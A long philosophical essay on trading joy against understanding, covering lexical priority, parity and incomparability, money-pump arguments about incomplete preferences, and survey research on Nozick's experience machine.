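- X has no understanding and no joy.
- Y has no understanding and a million units of joy.
- Z has one unit of understanding and no joy.

She ranks Z above Y and Y above X. Continuity requires some gamble between X and Z that is exactly as good to her as Y, which is a certain million units of joy with no understanding. But a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of Z, and X otherwise, has an average understanding of 0.000000001, so she prefers it to Y. She would prefer the gamble at any chance of Z above zero. At zero she gets X, which is worse than Y, so no gamble is exactly as good as Y and her ranking violates continuity.

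She can't easily keep her ranking of futures and refuse the gamble. Since understanding trumps joy, she prefers one unit of it to a billion billion units of joy. By Independence, she prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of that understanding to the same chance of that joy. The chance of joy is worth a billion units on average, so if she ranks gambles that involve only joy by their averages, she prefers it to a guaranteed million units. By transitivity, she prefers the tiny chance of understanding to the guaranteed million units of joy.

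The same reasoning leaves joy with almost no influence on how she lives. Joy only decides between options that tie in average understanding, and such ties hardly ever occur, because nearly everything a person does slightly affects how much she is likely to understand. She would skip a friend's wedding for an evening's reading unless going to the wedding would help her understand more. This is worse than the asceticism Ross tried to avoid, but it isn't a contradiction. Her preferences contain no cycles, so nobody could exploit her through a cycle of trades.

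However, no utility function can represent her preferences. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no assignment of single real numbers can represent a lexical ranking of two continuously varying quantities. Suppose there were such an assignment. At every level of understanding, a future with one unit of joy must get a higher number than a future with none, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps at different levels can't overlap, since every future with more understanding gets a higher number than every future with less. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of understanding would have a fraction of its own. But this is impossible, because all the fractions can be arranged in a single endless list, and no such list can include every level of a continuous quantity.

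Also in 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that ordered lists of numbers do work. Someone who meets the other conditions but not Continuity still maximises a list whose first entry matters most and whose later entries only break ties. The woman's list for Z is (1, 0) and her list for Y is (0, 1,000,000). Ross therefore withdrew more than he needed to in 1939. He was right that enough pleasure would match virtue if the worth of each were a single number and equal amounts of pleasure always added the same worth. But a single ranking can include both goods without having that structure, so his 1930 view was at least consistent.

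A milder priority can also satisfy Continuity, despite Griffin's name for it. Suppose a man scores a future by adding its units of understanding to J/(J + 10), where J is its units of joy. Ten units of joy add 0.5 and a million add about 0.99999, but no amount adds 1. He would never give up a whole unit of understanding for guaranteed joy, however much was offered. He would give up a tenth of a unit for 10 units of joy, and he would take a guaranteed million units of joy over the one-in-a-billion chance. If he ranks gambles by their average score, his scores are ordinary utilities and he meets all four conditions.

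### A chain of small trades

The spectrum argument, which Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels made prominent in the 1990s, challenges both forms of priority. It starts with a year of the deepest scientific understanding, labeled depth 10. Ten years at depth 9 seem better, because the loss of depth is small and the gain in time is large. A hundred years at depth 8 seem better again. After ten such trades, the result is ten billion years in a warm bath, with plenty of pleasure and no understanding. If every trade was an improvement and betterness is transitive, the bath is better than the year of science.

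Lexical priority blocks this conclusion, but at a surprising point. If we measure understanding by depth multiplied by years, the total rises from 10 at the start to 90, then 800, and eventually to a billion at depth 1. Someone who ranks lives by total understanding will therefore accept the first nine trades and refuse only the last. She prefers a billion years in the bath with very little understanding to a year as a great scientist, which is not what admirers of Socrates wanted. If she ranks lives by their greatest depth instead, she must refuse the first trade, and even a thousand years at depth 9.99.

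Temkin and Rachels took arguments of this kind to show that betterness is not transitive. That would let us accept every trade and still prefer the science to the bath. But someone with these preferences could pay for each of the ten trades and then pay again to return to the beginning. We should want a very good reason before giving up transitivity, and our judgment about a bath that lasts ten billion years is not especially reliable.

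Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve replied in 2003 that the argument resembles Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Even if, from any depth, some slightly lower depth would be better given enough time, the acceptable drops might shrink, taking depth from 10 to 7.5, then 6.25, then 5.625, without ever going below 5. This defeats versions of the argument that assume only that some small drop is always acceptable, but not the chain above, which drops by a whole level each time.

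If the chain has fixed steps, anyone who keeps both transitivity and the priority of knowledge over pleasure has to object to a particular trade, unless two neighbours are incomparable. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that, if all the options are comparable, the chain must contain a good that, in sufficient quantity, outranks any amount of the next good down. This seems to imply a sharp drop in value between two goods that are almost alike.

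The second trade need not be a gain if extra years add less and less value. Suppose that n years at depth d are worth (2d + 2) × n/(n + 1). One year at depth 10 is then worth 11, and ten years at depth 9 are worth about 18.2. A hundred years at depth 8 are worth about 17.8, so the second trade is a small loss. Although depth 8 is nearly as good as depth 9, no number of years at depth 8 can match ten years at depth 9, because their total value never exceeds 18. The endless bath is never worth more than 2.

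This is the best defence of a limited priority for understanding, and it depends entirely on the ceilings. A hedonist can ask why a happy year that feels as good as any other should be worth almost nothing because many came before it. The same formula applied to pain would imply something worse, that the billionth year of agony hardly matters. Someone who puts a ceiling on the value of joy therefore has to explain why the badness of pain has none.

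## Two lives of which neither is better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the example, neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

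Choosing between a joyful life and a life of understanding can put someone in the same position. The woman with no exact rate values a unit of understanding at between 1 and 3 units of joy. Suppose she could play in a dance band, which would give her Future A (10 units of joy and 2 of understanding), or study how cells age, which would give her Future B (4 units of joy and 6 of understanding). She calls one life better than another only if it scores higher at every rate in her range.

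### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out Raz's reasoning in general form. Applied to the two futures, it runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The first premise is true of the woman because A scores higher at a rate of 1 and B scores higher at a rate of 3. For the second premise, we can add one unit of joy to the band life. A+ then has 11 units of joy and 2 of understanding, and it scores one unit higher than A at every rate.

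The argument depends most on the third premise. The extra joy raises the rate at which the two lives tie from 1.5 to 1.75. A+ leads B by 13 to 10 at a rate of 1 but trails by 17 to 22 at a rate of 3, so she still can't rank them. If A and B had been equally good, any extra joy, however small, would have made A+ better than B. The band life would need more than 6 extra units of joy to score higher than B at every rate.

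These sums show that the premises can all be true together, but not that they are true of anyone, since we simply gave the woman a range of rates. Chang has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a particular example. We could improve the band life in tiny steps, from clearly worse than the laboratory life to clearly better. Chang thinks that when two lives are so different, one tiny step can't turn the worse life into the better one. So some version of the band life must be neither better nor worse than the laboratory life. That version can't be exactly as good either, because then half a step down would make it worse and half a step up would make it better. One whole step would then take the band life from worse to better, which Chang has ruled out.

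Someone with a fixed exchange rate will deny that tiny steps have so little effect. At a rate of exactly 2, the band life ties with the laboratory life at 12 units of joy, so any step across that point, however small, changes which life is better. Chang's premise is persuasive only if we already doubt that people have such exact rates. Most of us probably do doubt it, at least about ourselves.

### Is there a ranking she doesn't know?

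Perhaps one life really is better, or they are equally good, and the woman can't tell which. Donald Regan defends a view of this kind. On this view, a single rate between 1 and 3 is correct, and she has a range only because she doesn't know which rate it is.

Chang replies with the example of choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A drinker may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. The drinker seems to know everything relevant, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her. Jeff McMahan objected that her memory of the coffee might fade before she tasted the tea, as he said had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang suggested comparing two dresses hanging side by side instead.

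Chang grants that people judge careers with less authority than they judge their own tastes. For cases where they have less authority, she imagines a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work in detail and concludes that neither shows more talent. Anyone who thinks such committees are always wrong has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

The woman choosing between the band and the laboratory has lived neither life, so she is in a worse position to compare her options than the coffee drinker. But even if she knew exactly how much joy and understanding each life would bring, she would still lack a rate for trading one against the other. The main difficulty for the ignorance view is that it is hard to say what further fact she would need to learn to find one.

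### Are the two lives incomparable?

Raz concludes that the options in such cases are incomparable. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on small improvements. People are indignant when someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. According to Raz, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. A scholar might be just as indignant at an offer to buy her curiosity.

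But if companionship and money were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, and this doesn't fit how people feel about them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that the relation seems one-sided, since we are offended at most by selling a friendship, not by buying one. She thinks people who refuse the money rank friendship above it, at least up to some very large sum.

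Incomparability also seems to leave the woman with no good reason for whichever life she chooses. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, argues that if many of our options are incomparable, reason can't guide most of our choices. The economist Amartya Sen thinks a choice is justified as long as no other option is better, and by that standard the woman may choose either life. This seems enough for a single choice. She has good reasons to play in a band and good reasons to study cells, and it would be odd if she could act on neither because they don't settle how the two lives rank.

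### Are they on a par?

Chang thinks the small-improvement argument shows less than Raz supposed. If neither of two things is better and they are not equally good, they might still be comparable by standing in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, although neither seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, and so comparable with him. Chang claims that a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with each one after that, up to Michelangelo.

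We can do the same with joy. A life with 2 units of understanding and 1 of joy is clearly worse than B. We can add joy to it one unit at a time until we reach A. If no single unit can make the life incomparable with B, then A is comparable with B.

Boot argues that the claim about small changes is mistaken, and *Parity and Comparability* objects that the claim may assume what Chang has to prove. The woman's ranking shows how the claim could fail. With 7 units of joy, the band life is worse than B at every rate. With 9 units, it leads B by 11 to 10 at a rate of 1 but is far behind at a rate of 3. Someone who believes in incomparability can say that it begins at 8 units, where the two lives tie at a rate of 1.

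Chang allows exceptions to her argument. Suppose one arrangement gives you 10 units of well-being and me 9, another gives you 9 and me 10, and we may call an arrangement better only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The two arrangements are incomparable under this rule, yet one more unit for you in the second makes it better than the first. Chang says her argument applies only where people can balance one consideration against another, and not where they follow a rule like this. The woman does both, because she balances joy against understanding but calls a life better only if it leads at every rate, so it is unclear whether Chang's argument applies to her.

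Chang compares parity to the distance between two cities, which has a size but favours neither. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that one city does not have more distance than the other, so the comparison does not explain how lives can differ in value without one being better.

Carlson defines parity using only "better than". In slightly simplified form, A and B are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third life is better than A and just short of better than B. A life is just short of better than B if it isn't better than B but every life better than it is better than B. In the woman's ranking, a life with 16 units of joy and 2 of understanding meets this condition. It beats A at every rate, ties with B at a rate of 3, and beats B at all lower rates. Any life that beats it at every rate must also beat B at every rate. So A and B are on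 a par by Carlson's definition, even though we have described her ranking using only a range of exchange rates. If he is right, parity may be less of a departure from ordinary comparison than Chang thinks.

### Is "better" just vague?

John Broome thinks cases like this arise because "better" is vague. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* he compares it with "redder". In a range of colours from pure red to a bluish purple, those at the red end are definitely redder than a certain reddish orange, those at the purple end are definitely not, and some in between are borderline. On this view every rate from 1 to 3 is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. One life is better at rates below 1.5 and the other at rates above it, so neither is definitely better.

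Broome once supported this with a principle that he now admits has exceptions. Under this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson gave a counterexample about choosing where to go on holiday. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large, and has no other preference about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely the better destination. But France is not large on some acceptable ways of drawing the line, and then it is no better than Ireland.

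Elson still accepts the vagueness view, and argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that it explains most of what is puzzling about these cases without relying on the principle.

Broome's better argument is that the undecided cases seem to come in degrees. At 10 units of joy, the band life is better than the laboratory at rates up to 1.5, which is a quarter of the woman's range. At 11 units it is better in three eighths of the range, and at 15 in seven eighths. If "better" is vague, we can say that the case for the band gets steadily stronger. Those who hold that it is simply false that the band life is better anywhere between 8 and 16 units need another explanation of why it seems so much closer to being better at 15.

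Chang makes the main objection in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the question by deciding to call him bald. But if the woman decides to call the band life better, she still doesn't know which life to want. A teacher judging two children's finger paintings can face the same difficulty, so it isn't just anxiety about an important decision. Chang considers whether there is a special vagueness about values that no decision about words would remove, but she doubts that it would explain anything.

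It would at least explain the degrees. Still, she is right that picking a rate of 2 would settle what the woman should do without giving her a reason to prefer that rate to 1.4. Ignorance and vagueness both imply that some ranking holds between the two lives. Raz and Chang deny that either life is better than the other or that the two are equally good. Their view fits the woman's position better, since we have fully described her values without producing a ranking.

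### Trading down

Whichever diagnosis is right, her lack of a ranking could cost her something. Suppose she starts with A+.

1. Someone offers her B in exchange for A+. She doesn't think B is worse, so she accepts.
2. He then offers her plain A in exchange for B. She doesn't think A is worse than B, so she accepts again.

She began with 11 units of joy and 2 of understanding, and now has 10 and 2. She has given up a unit of joy for nothing, which leaves her worse off at every rate she accepts. If she then pays a small fee to get A+ back, he can begin again. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

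A person with cyclic preferences has a worse problem, because she wants to make each trade, while this woman merely has no objection to them. She could have refused either offer without acting against her preferences, so they permit the pump's loss without requiring it.

Chang thinks such losses can be rational. In her example, someone turns down a banking career for interior design, then leaves design for a banking job like the first but without the bonus. She argues that in a world where one option was always at least as good as the other and everyone could see which, people would never decide anything for themselves, because their reasons would always settle what to do. She thinks the purpose of hard choices is to give us the freedom to change direction, even at a loss.

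Broome is less forgiving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows people to change their minds and end up worse off, provided they disown the earlier choice. Someone who endorses both choices at once is in what he calls "a puzzling condition".

Chang's defence works for a musician who gives up the stage for the laboratory after ten years and later misses performing enough to go back, even for less joy. It doesn't work for a woman who knows about both offers in advance and makes both trades in one afternoon. She has not changed direction, and she could have seen that the two trades together would leave her with one unit of joy less.

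### The dispute over completeness

The woman can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. After trading A+ for B, she turns down A because it is worse than A+, and keeps B. She still does not rank A against B, and she has lost nothing by her own standards.

Johan Gustafsson rejects this solution. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he defends all the standard conditions on preferences, including Completeness, by describing what can happen to people who violate them. He holds that only the options still open affect what it is rational to choose. Suppose two women with the same values both have B, and someone offers each of them A. Only one used to have A+. The rule forbids only her to accept, though both women face the same two futures. If Gustafsson is right that lost options are irrelevant, both may accept, and the woman who had A+ can lose a unit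 of joy without choosing irrationally at either step. He takes this as a reason to think the gap in her preferences was irrational.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley recommends the rule in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid ending up with something worse than they could have had by following it, so money pumps don't show that such agents must complete their preferences.

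Much depends on whether past options should affect later choices. Someone with complete and transitive preferences can naturally ignore the options she turned down, because she can always compare the ones she still has. For the woman with a range of rates, the fact that she gave up A+ is useful information, and to forbid her to use it is close to assuming that she should have had an exact rate all along. The rule does have the drawback that she must remember what she has given up.

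Thornley was writing about whether advanced AI systems must come to behave as if they maximised a utility function. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had discussed the same question in *Why Subagents?* (2019), which describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. Our woman would be a committee of two, one valuing a unit of understanding at 1 unit of joy and the other at 3. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that members of such a committee would often do better by making agreements in advance, and that this would push the committee towards complete preferences.

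In one such case, the woman has 10 units of each good, and a coin toss will decide which of two offers she gets. If it lands heads, she can give up 4 units of understanding to gain 6 of joy. If it lands tails, she can give up 5 units of joy to gain 4 of understanding.

| | Rate of 1 | Rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting after heads | +2 | −6 |
| Accepting after tails | −1 | +7 |
| Agreeing beforehand to accept either (average) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

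If the committee waits for the toss, one member or the other will veto whichever offer comes. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, both gain on average. But only a person with a rate between 1.25 and 1.5 would want both trades, so the agreement makes the woman act as though her rate were in that range.

Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a formal rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. He argued that an agent could follow it without being exploited and without coming to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley still relies on incomplete preferences in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which proposes training AI agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later.

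How far the gaps close depends on what an agent can foresee. Suppose the woman knew every offer she would ever get and how likely it was, and judged gambles by their averages at each rate. If her plans could include coin tosses, any plan that no other plan beat at every rate would be the best one at some single rate from 1 to 3. She would then behave like someone with an exact rate, although her values wouldn't determine which one. Nobody can foresee that much about a life, so in practice she can keep most of her gaps. Wentworth and Lorell have a good argument that she would gain by closing some of them, but it doesn't show that she contradicts herself by having them.

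### The two boxes

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a different problem for people with incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the band life and which contains the laboratory life. The woman doesn't see how the coin lands, but she sees someone add one unit of joy to whichever life is in the left box. Should she prefer that box?

| | Left box | Right box |
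|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ (11 joy, 2 understanding) | B (4 joy, 6 understanding) |
| Tails | B+ (5 joy, 6 understanding) | A (10 joy, 2 understanding) |

Hare thinks she should take the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold either life, and only the left one has a bonus. If k is the exchange rate between joy and understanding, the left box is worth 8 + 4k on average and the right box 7 + 4k, so the left is better by one unit whatever the rate.

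On the other hand, she has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A, so she knows that if she opened the boxes she would stop preferring the left one, whatever she found. It seems strange to prefer it now only because she can't see inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little agreement on which argument is right.

If the woman satisfies every condition except Completeness, she has to take the left box, which gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, over the right box, which gives her an even chance of A or B. She prefers A+ to A, so by Independence she prefers the left box to an even chance of A or B+. She prefers B+ to B, so by Independence again she prefers an even chance of A or B+ to the right box. By Transitivity, she prefers the left box to the right box.

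It is also not so strange that looking inside would remove her preference. While the boxes are closed, each is equally likely to hold the joyful life, so only the bonus distinguishes them. If she opened them, she would learn which held more joy and which held more understanding, and she has no way to settle that comparison.

The choice is easy on the ignorance and vagueness views, because the left box is better at every rate that might be correct or acceptable. Those who think no rates underlie her preferences have more room to disagree with Hare. But anyone who refuses the bonus because it wouldn't settle the choice once the boxes were open should also refuse Wentworth and Lorell's kind of agreement, because neither result of the coin toss would bring her an offer she preferred to what she had.

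## The experience machine and what people choose

We made up the rates for the woman choosing between the band and the laboratory, but real people have answered a similar question in surveys. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would leave our lives for a machine that could give us any experience we wanted, and he expected us to refuse. For several decades most philosophers who discussed the case thought it refuted hedonism, but the survey results have made that harder to believe.

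### Nozick's two versions

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You are floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you think it is all really happening. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay out to look after them.

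In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to the machine and asked whether to enter it for the rest of your life. In this version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machine, you forget having entered it, and a random device can supply surprises. Nozick also dropped the earlier version's breaks every two years, which removed a distraction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9% of the people who refused the earlier version in one survey said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

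In 1974 Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the machine. We want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. We also want to be people of a certain kind, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine limits us to a world people have made, without contact with any deeper reality.

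He then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would make you whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would bring about in the world any result you would have produced. He still finds them disturbing, because they would live our lives for us. He suggests that perhaps we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

The later version puts more weight on contact with reality. Nozick says few of us would want our children to have happy lives in which critics only pretended to admire their work and their families secretly detested them, even if they never found out. He thinks a machine that gave everyone you care about the same illusion might be less objectionable than a private one, but he would still object to it. He doesn't object to a short visit, which might teach you something.

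### From refusing to valuing

Even if most people would refuse to plug in, it doesn't follow directly that contact with reality is good in itself, since most people also want money, which is valuable only as a means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is worth caring about. This fits Nozick's view that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. Refusals are then evidence that contact with reality is good in itself, but only if nothing else explains them better.

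In 2000, Matthew Silverstein offered hedonists another explanation, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so that even the wish to stay out of the machine comes from a concern for pleasure. But people who refuse are turning down the more pleasant life, so Silverstein has to appeal to a desire for pleasure that they are not aware of. The origin of a desire also does not settle what it is a desire for. A woman who took up chess because her father praised her for it may now want to play whether or not anyone praises her.

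Hedonists can use Silverstein's idea to make a more modest argument. If we came to want contact with reality only because people who want it usually lead more pleasant lives, then our wanting it is poor evidence that it is good in itself. Some concern for pleasure probably also affects people's answers. People put off the dentist even when they know they would be better off afterwards, and Nozick can't stop readers from dreading the tank by telling them to ignore the dread.

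### How much happiness?

In 1974, Nozick doesn't discuss how much happiness a person would give up to stay in reality. In 1989 he does discuss amounts, beginning with a different trade. He compares two lives with the same total happiness, one in which happiness rises over the years and one in which it falls. He thinks most of us would prefer the rising life, even if the falling life contained slightly more happiness, but he allows that we might choose differently if it contained vastly more. So he trades the direction of a life against its total happiness, giving direction more weight than a tiebreaker but not lexical priority.

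Nozick says something similar about depth, which is closer to understanding. He thinks it might be best of all to be Socrates satisfied, but that we would give up some happiness to gain Socrates' depth. He doesn't say how much. When he considers whether happiness might still be most of what matters, he asks how anyone could estimate percentages on such a question, and offers only that happiness plays a small part in his own reflections. That is weak evidence, because people can care a great deal about things they seldom reflect on, such as being able to breathe.

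Nozick never applies the remark about vastly greater totals to the machine. He asks whether a life on the machine would be the best possible life, or tie for best, and tells readers not to compare it with a dire alternative such as a life of torture. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to find out whether anything besides experience matters, but it rules out some of the comparisons that would reveal an exchange rate between joy and understanding.

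Suppose a woman thinks contact with reality is worth 50 units of joy, and the machine offers her 60. If her real life contains 20 units of joy, she refuses, because 20 plus 50 is more than 60. If an illness reduces the joy in her real life to minus 30, she enters, because minus 30 plus 50 is less than 60. She values contact just as much in both cases. Someone who refuses the machine in good health but would accept it in constant agony isn't inconsistent, and she doesn't give contact lexical priority over joy.

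### Contact is not understanding

The experience machine sets joy against contact with reality, which is different from setting it against understanding. Nozick makes a similar distinction when he says that the connection to reality is what is valuable, not simply having true beliefs. He mentions deep understanding of nature separately, as one of the things we want to experience besides happiness.

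A mathematician could enter the experience machine and ask for ten years of work on prime numbers. If she works through a valid proof there and sees why each step follows, her theorem is as true as it would be in a university, and she may understand it just as well, even though she no longer has real colleagues or a real blackboard.

Whether she understands the proof depends on how the machine produces her experiences. If she does the reasoning and the program only supplies the paper and the view from the window, her understanding seems intact. If the program puts every thought into her head, including the sense that the argument works, she would have felt just as satisfied with an invalid proof. She would then be close to someone who takes a pill that gives the joy of discovery without the discovery. Nozick has customers choose their experiences in advance and thinks a person on the machine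 would make no choices, which suggests the second kind of machine.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real objects made of digital processes, so people in a virtual world can have mostly true beliefs about it. The same might be true of a biologist who spends those years in a simulated forest. On this view, someone who has always lived in a simulation and thinks there is a tree in front of her is right, though the tree consists of computation. The argument is less convincing for Nozick's customer, who grew up outside the machine and has forgotten entering it. When she thinks about trees, she presumably means the kind she used to climb. She is also wrong about things that matter more to her than trees, such as her belief that her husband loves her, when he is part of a program.

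A person could therefore refuse the machine because she wants contact with reality, wants to be right about her own life, wants to understand nature, or would miss her husband. Only some of these reasons involve understanding.

### How many people refuse?

*Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers 2014) describes a survey in which first-year marketing and philosophy students each received one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred to live in reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 71% of their respondents refused the machine.

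Some of the students who refused were answering a different question from Nozick's. About a third of those who refused gave reasons he had ruled out, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Another tenth, by Weijers's count, added something to the story, for instance by finding the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects to that second count, because Nozick's own complaint is partly that the machine is artificial.

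Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, gives evidence that philosophers don't follow the thought experiment's instructions better than laypeople do. Among philosophers who chose reality, 46% either ignored part of the scenario or embellished it, compared with 39% of laypeople. Several philosophers said that they couldn't abandon a husband, a son or a girlfriend, although Nozick had asked readers to set such duties aside. When Löhr gave the same people several versions of the case, the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's.

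Mixed answers are not always contradictory, though. Some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. A person may have good reason to give both answers if she expects to miss her own friends and knows nothing about the stranger's.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing how they perceive the world. The pill was accepted by 53%, compared with 29% for the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a different trade, between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. Still, 47% refused a pill that would have left them in the real world with their friends, and whatever put them off may also explain some refusals of the machine.

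### Waking up inside

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now leave. He gave different groups different descriptions of the life outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported three of the results, and the fourth comes from Weijers.

| What the students learned about real life | Chose to return to it |
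|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| No description | 54% |
| It is not at all like their life so far | 41% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result alone proves little, since hedonists would avoid the prison and so would many people who value reality. Monaco is more surprising. Life there is real and presumably very pleasant. If it is at least as joyful as the life she has, a person who cared only about joy and contact with reality should choose it, however she traded one off against the other. Half the students chose the machine. If they believed what De Brigard told them about Monaco, they must have cared about something besides joy and contact with reality.

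De Brigard thinks people were favouring their existing lives. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, and *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment that seems to show it. Researchers rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% swapped when they had the chance. If the students had wanted whichever they liked better, about half should have swapped, because about half would have received the one they liked less. People also tend to value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. If status quo bias explains why people refuse to enter the machine, and why people who imagine being inside it refuse to leave, their refusals are weak evidence about the value of reality.

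We shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. De Brigard had 24 students in each group, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. With groups that small, chance could move a result of 50% by 20 points in either direction.

### Bias or attachment?

Basil Smith replied in 2011 that people may have good reasons for staying where they are. Someone who leaves the machine for Monaco loses everyone she knows, and wanting to keep one's friends is not irrational. Smith ran his own surveys with a more varied group from two countries. When he emphasised that respondents would have to start a new life in reality, 71% preferred the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's most similar version. He also tested a version in which the people respondents knew would be recreated outside the machine.

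The same point applies to a scenario Weijers invented to expose the bias. A philosopher at a conference learns that he has been in a machine, takes a blue pill, and wakes up in a slightly duller real world. Nearly all his friends and relatives turn out to be in machines of their own or never to have existed, and the man who should be his father isn't really the person he called Dad. Weijers says far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's case. But a man who goes back to the machine may do so because he misses his family rather than because he prefers the status quo.

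Weijers (2018) tested the importance of relationships more directly in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides that has not been peer reviewed. His respondents were adults in the United States who took paid online surveys. The machine offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, no illness, and simulated company with improved versions of their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines, so staying in reality meant living without them. Of these, 68% said they should accept.

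This supports Smith's point that many people who prefer reality seem to want it largely because of who is in it. It doesn't show whether they want the actual people or only the continuing experience of them, because the machine offered the experience in both versions, but the actual people were available only in the first. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), another set of slides, adds cases that would separate people from places, but Weijers had not yet surveyed anyone about them.

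The gap between the 42% and the 16% of students who accepted Nozick's machine does not show that people are warming to the idea, because the respondents and the wording were different. Weijers also found that people with more interest in virtual reality, and people who had recently felt depressed, were more likely to accept. He warns that he did not correct for the number of traits he tested, so some of these links may be due to chance. Still, we should expect a link with depression if people weigh joy against reality, since those with less joy have more to gain.

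### The stranger called Boris

Weijers made his main attempt to remove the bias in a 2014 paper, where he asked roughly 80 students about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other. The students were asked which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and about 55% chose the machine.

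So acceptance rose from 16% to about 55%, but Boris's divided past may explain only part of the rise. In an earlier run with slightly different wording, Weijers also tested a version in which someone simply offers Boris a place in the machine. There 45 of 93 students thought he should take it, compared with 75 of 124 when he had a divided past. If his past made no difference, there was about a one in twenty chance of a gap that large (12 percentage points). The rest of the rise must come from other changes, such as deciding for a stranger. Deciding for a stranger might also weaken the pull of the status quo, or it might just make people forget what the stranger would lose.

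Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, makes two objections to this research. De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in the machine, which made status quo bias favour the machine instead of removing the bias. Weijers avoided that mistake but made Boris's life in the machine far more pleasant than his real one. Someone can think reality is good in itself and still think Boris should choose the machine, because so much pleasure is worth more. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism".

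The second objection is correct, and it applies to every survey in which the machine offers more joy. A hedonist will accept such an offer, and so will a pluralist for whom the extra joy outweighs the lost understanding. One of De Brigard's results fits the pluralist explanation, since far fewer people chose to return to a real prison than to a real mansion.

De Brigard (2025) restates his position in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk. He also points to virtual worlds like Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. The title is stronger than this evidence supports. If bias explains why people refuse the machine, that removes one reason to think contact with reality matters, but it doesn't give us a reason to think contact is unimportant. Users of Second Life also know they are in a virtual world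 and meet other real people there, so they have given up much less than Nozick's customer.

### Making the two lives equally happy

Rowland remedied this by stipulating that Boris knows he will be just as happy in reality as in the machine. Of 81 people who answered online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Of the other eight, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

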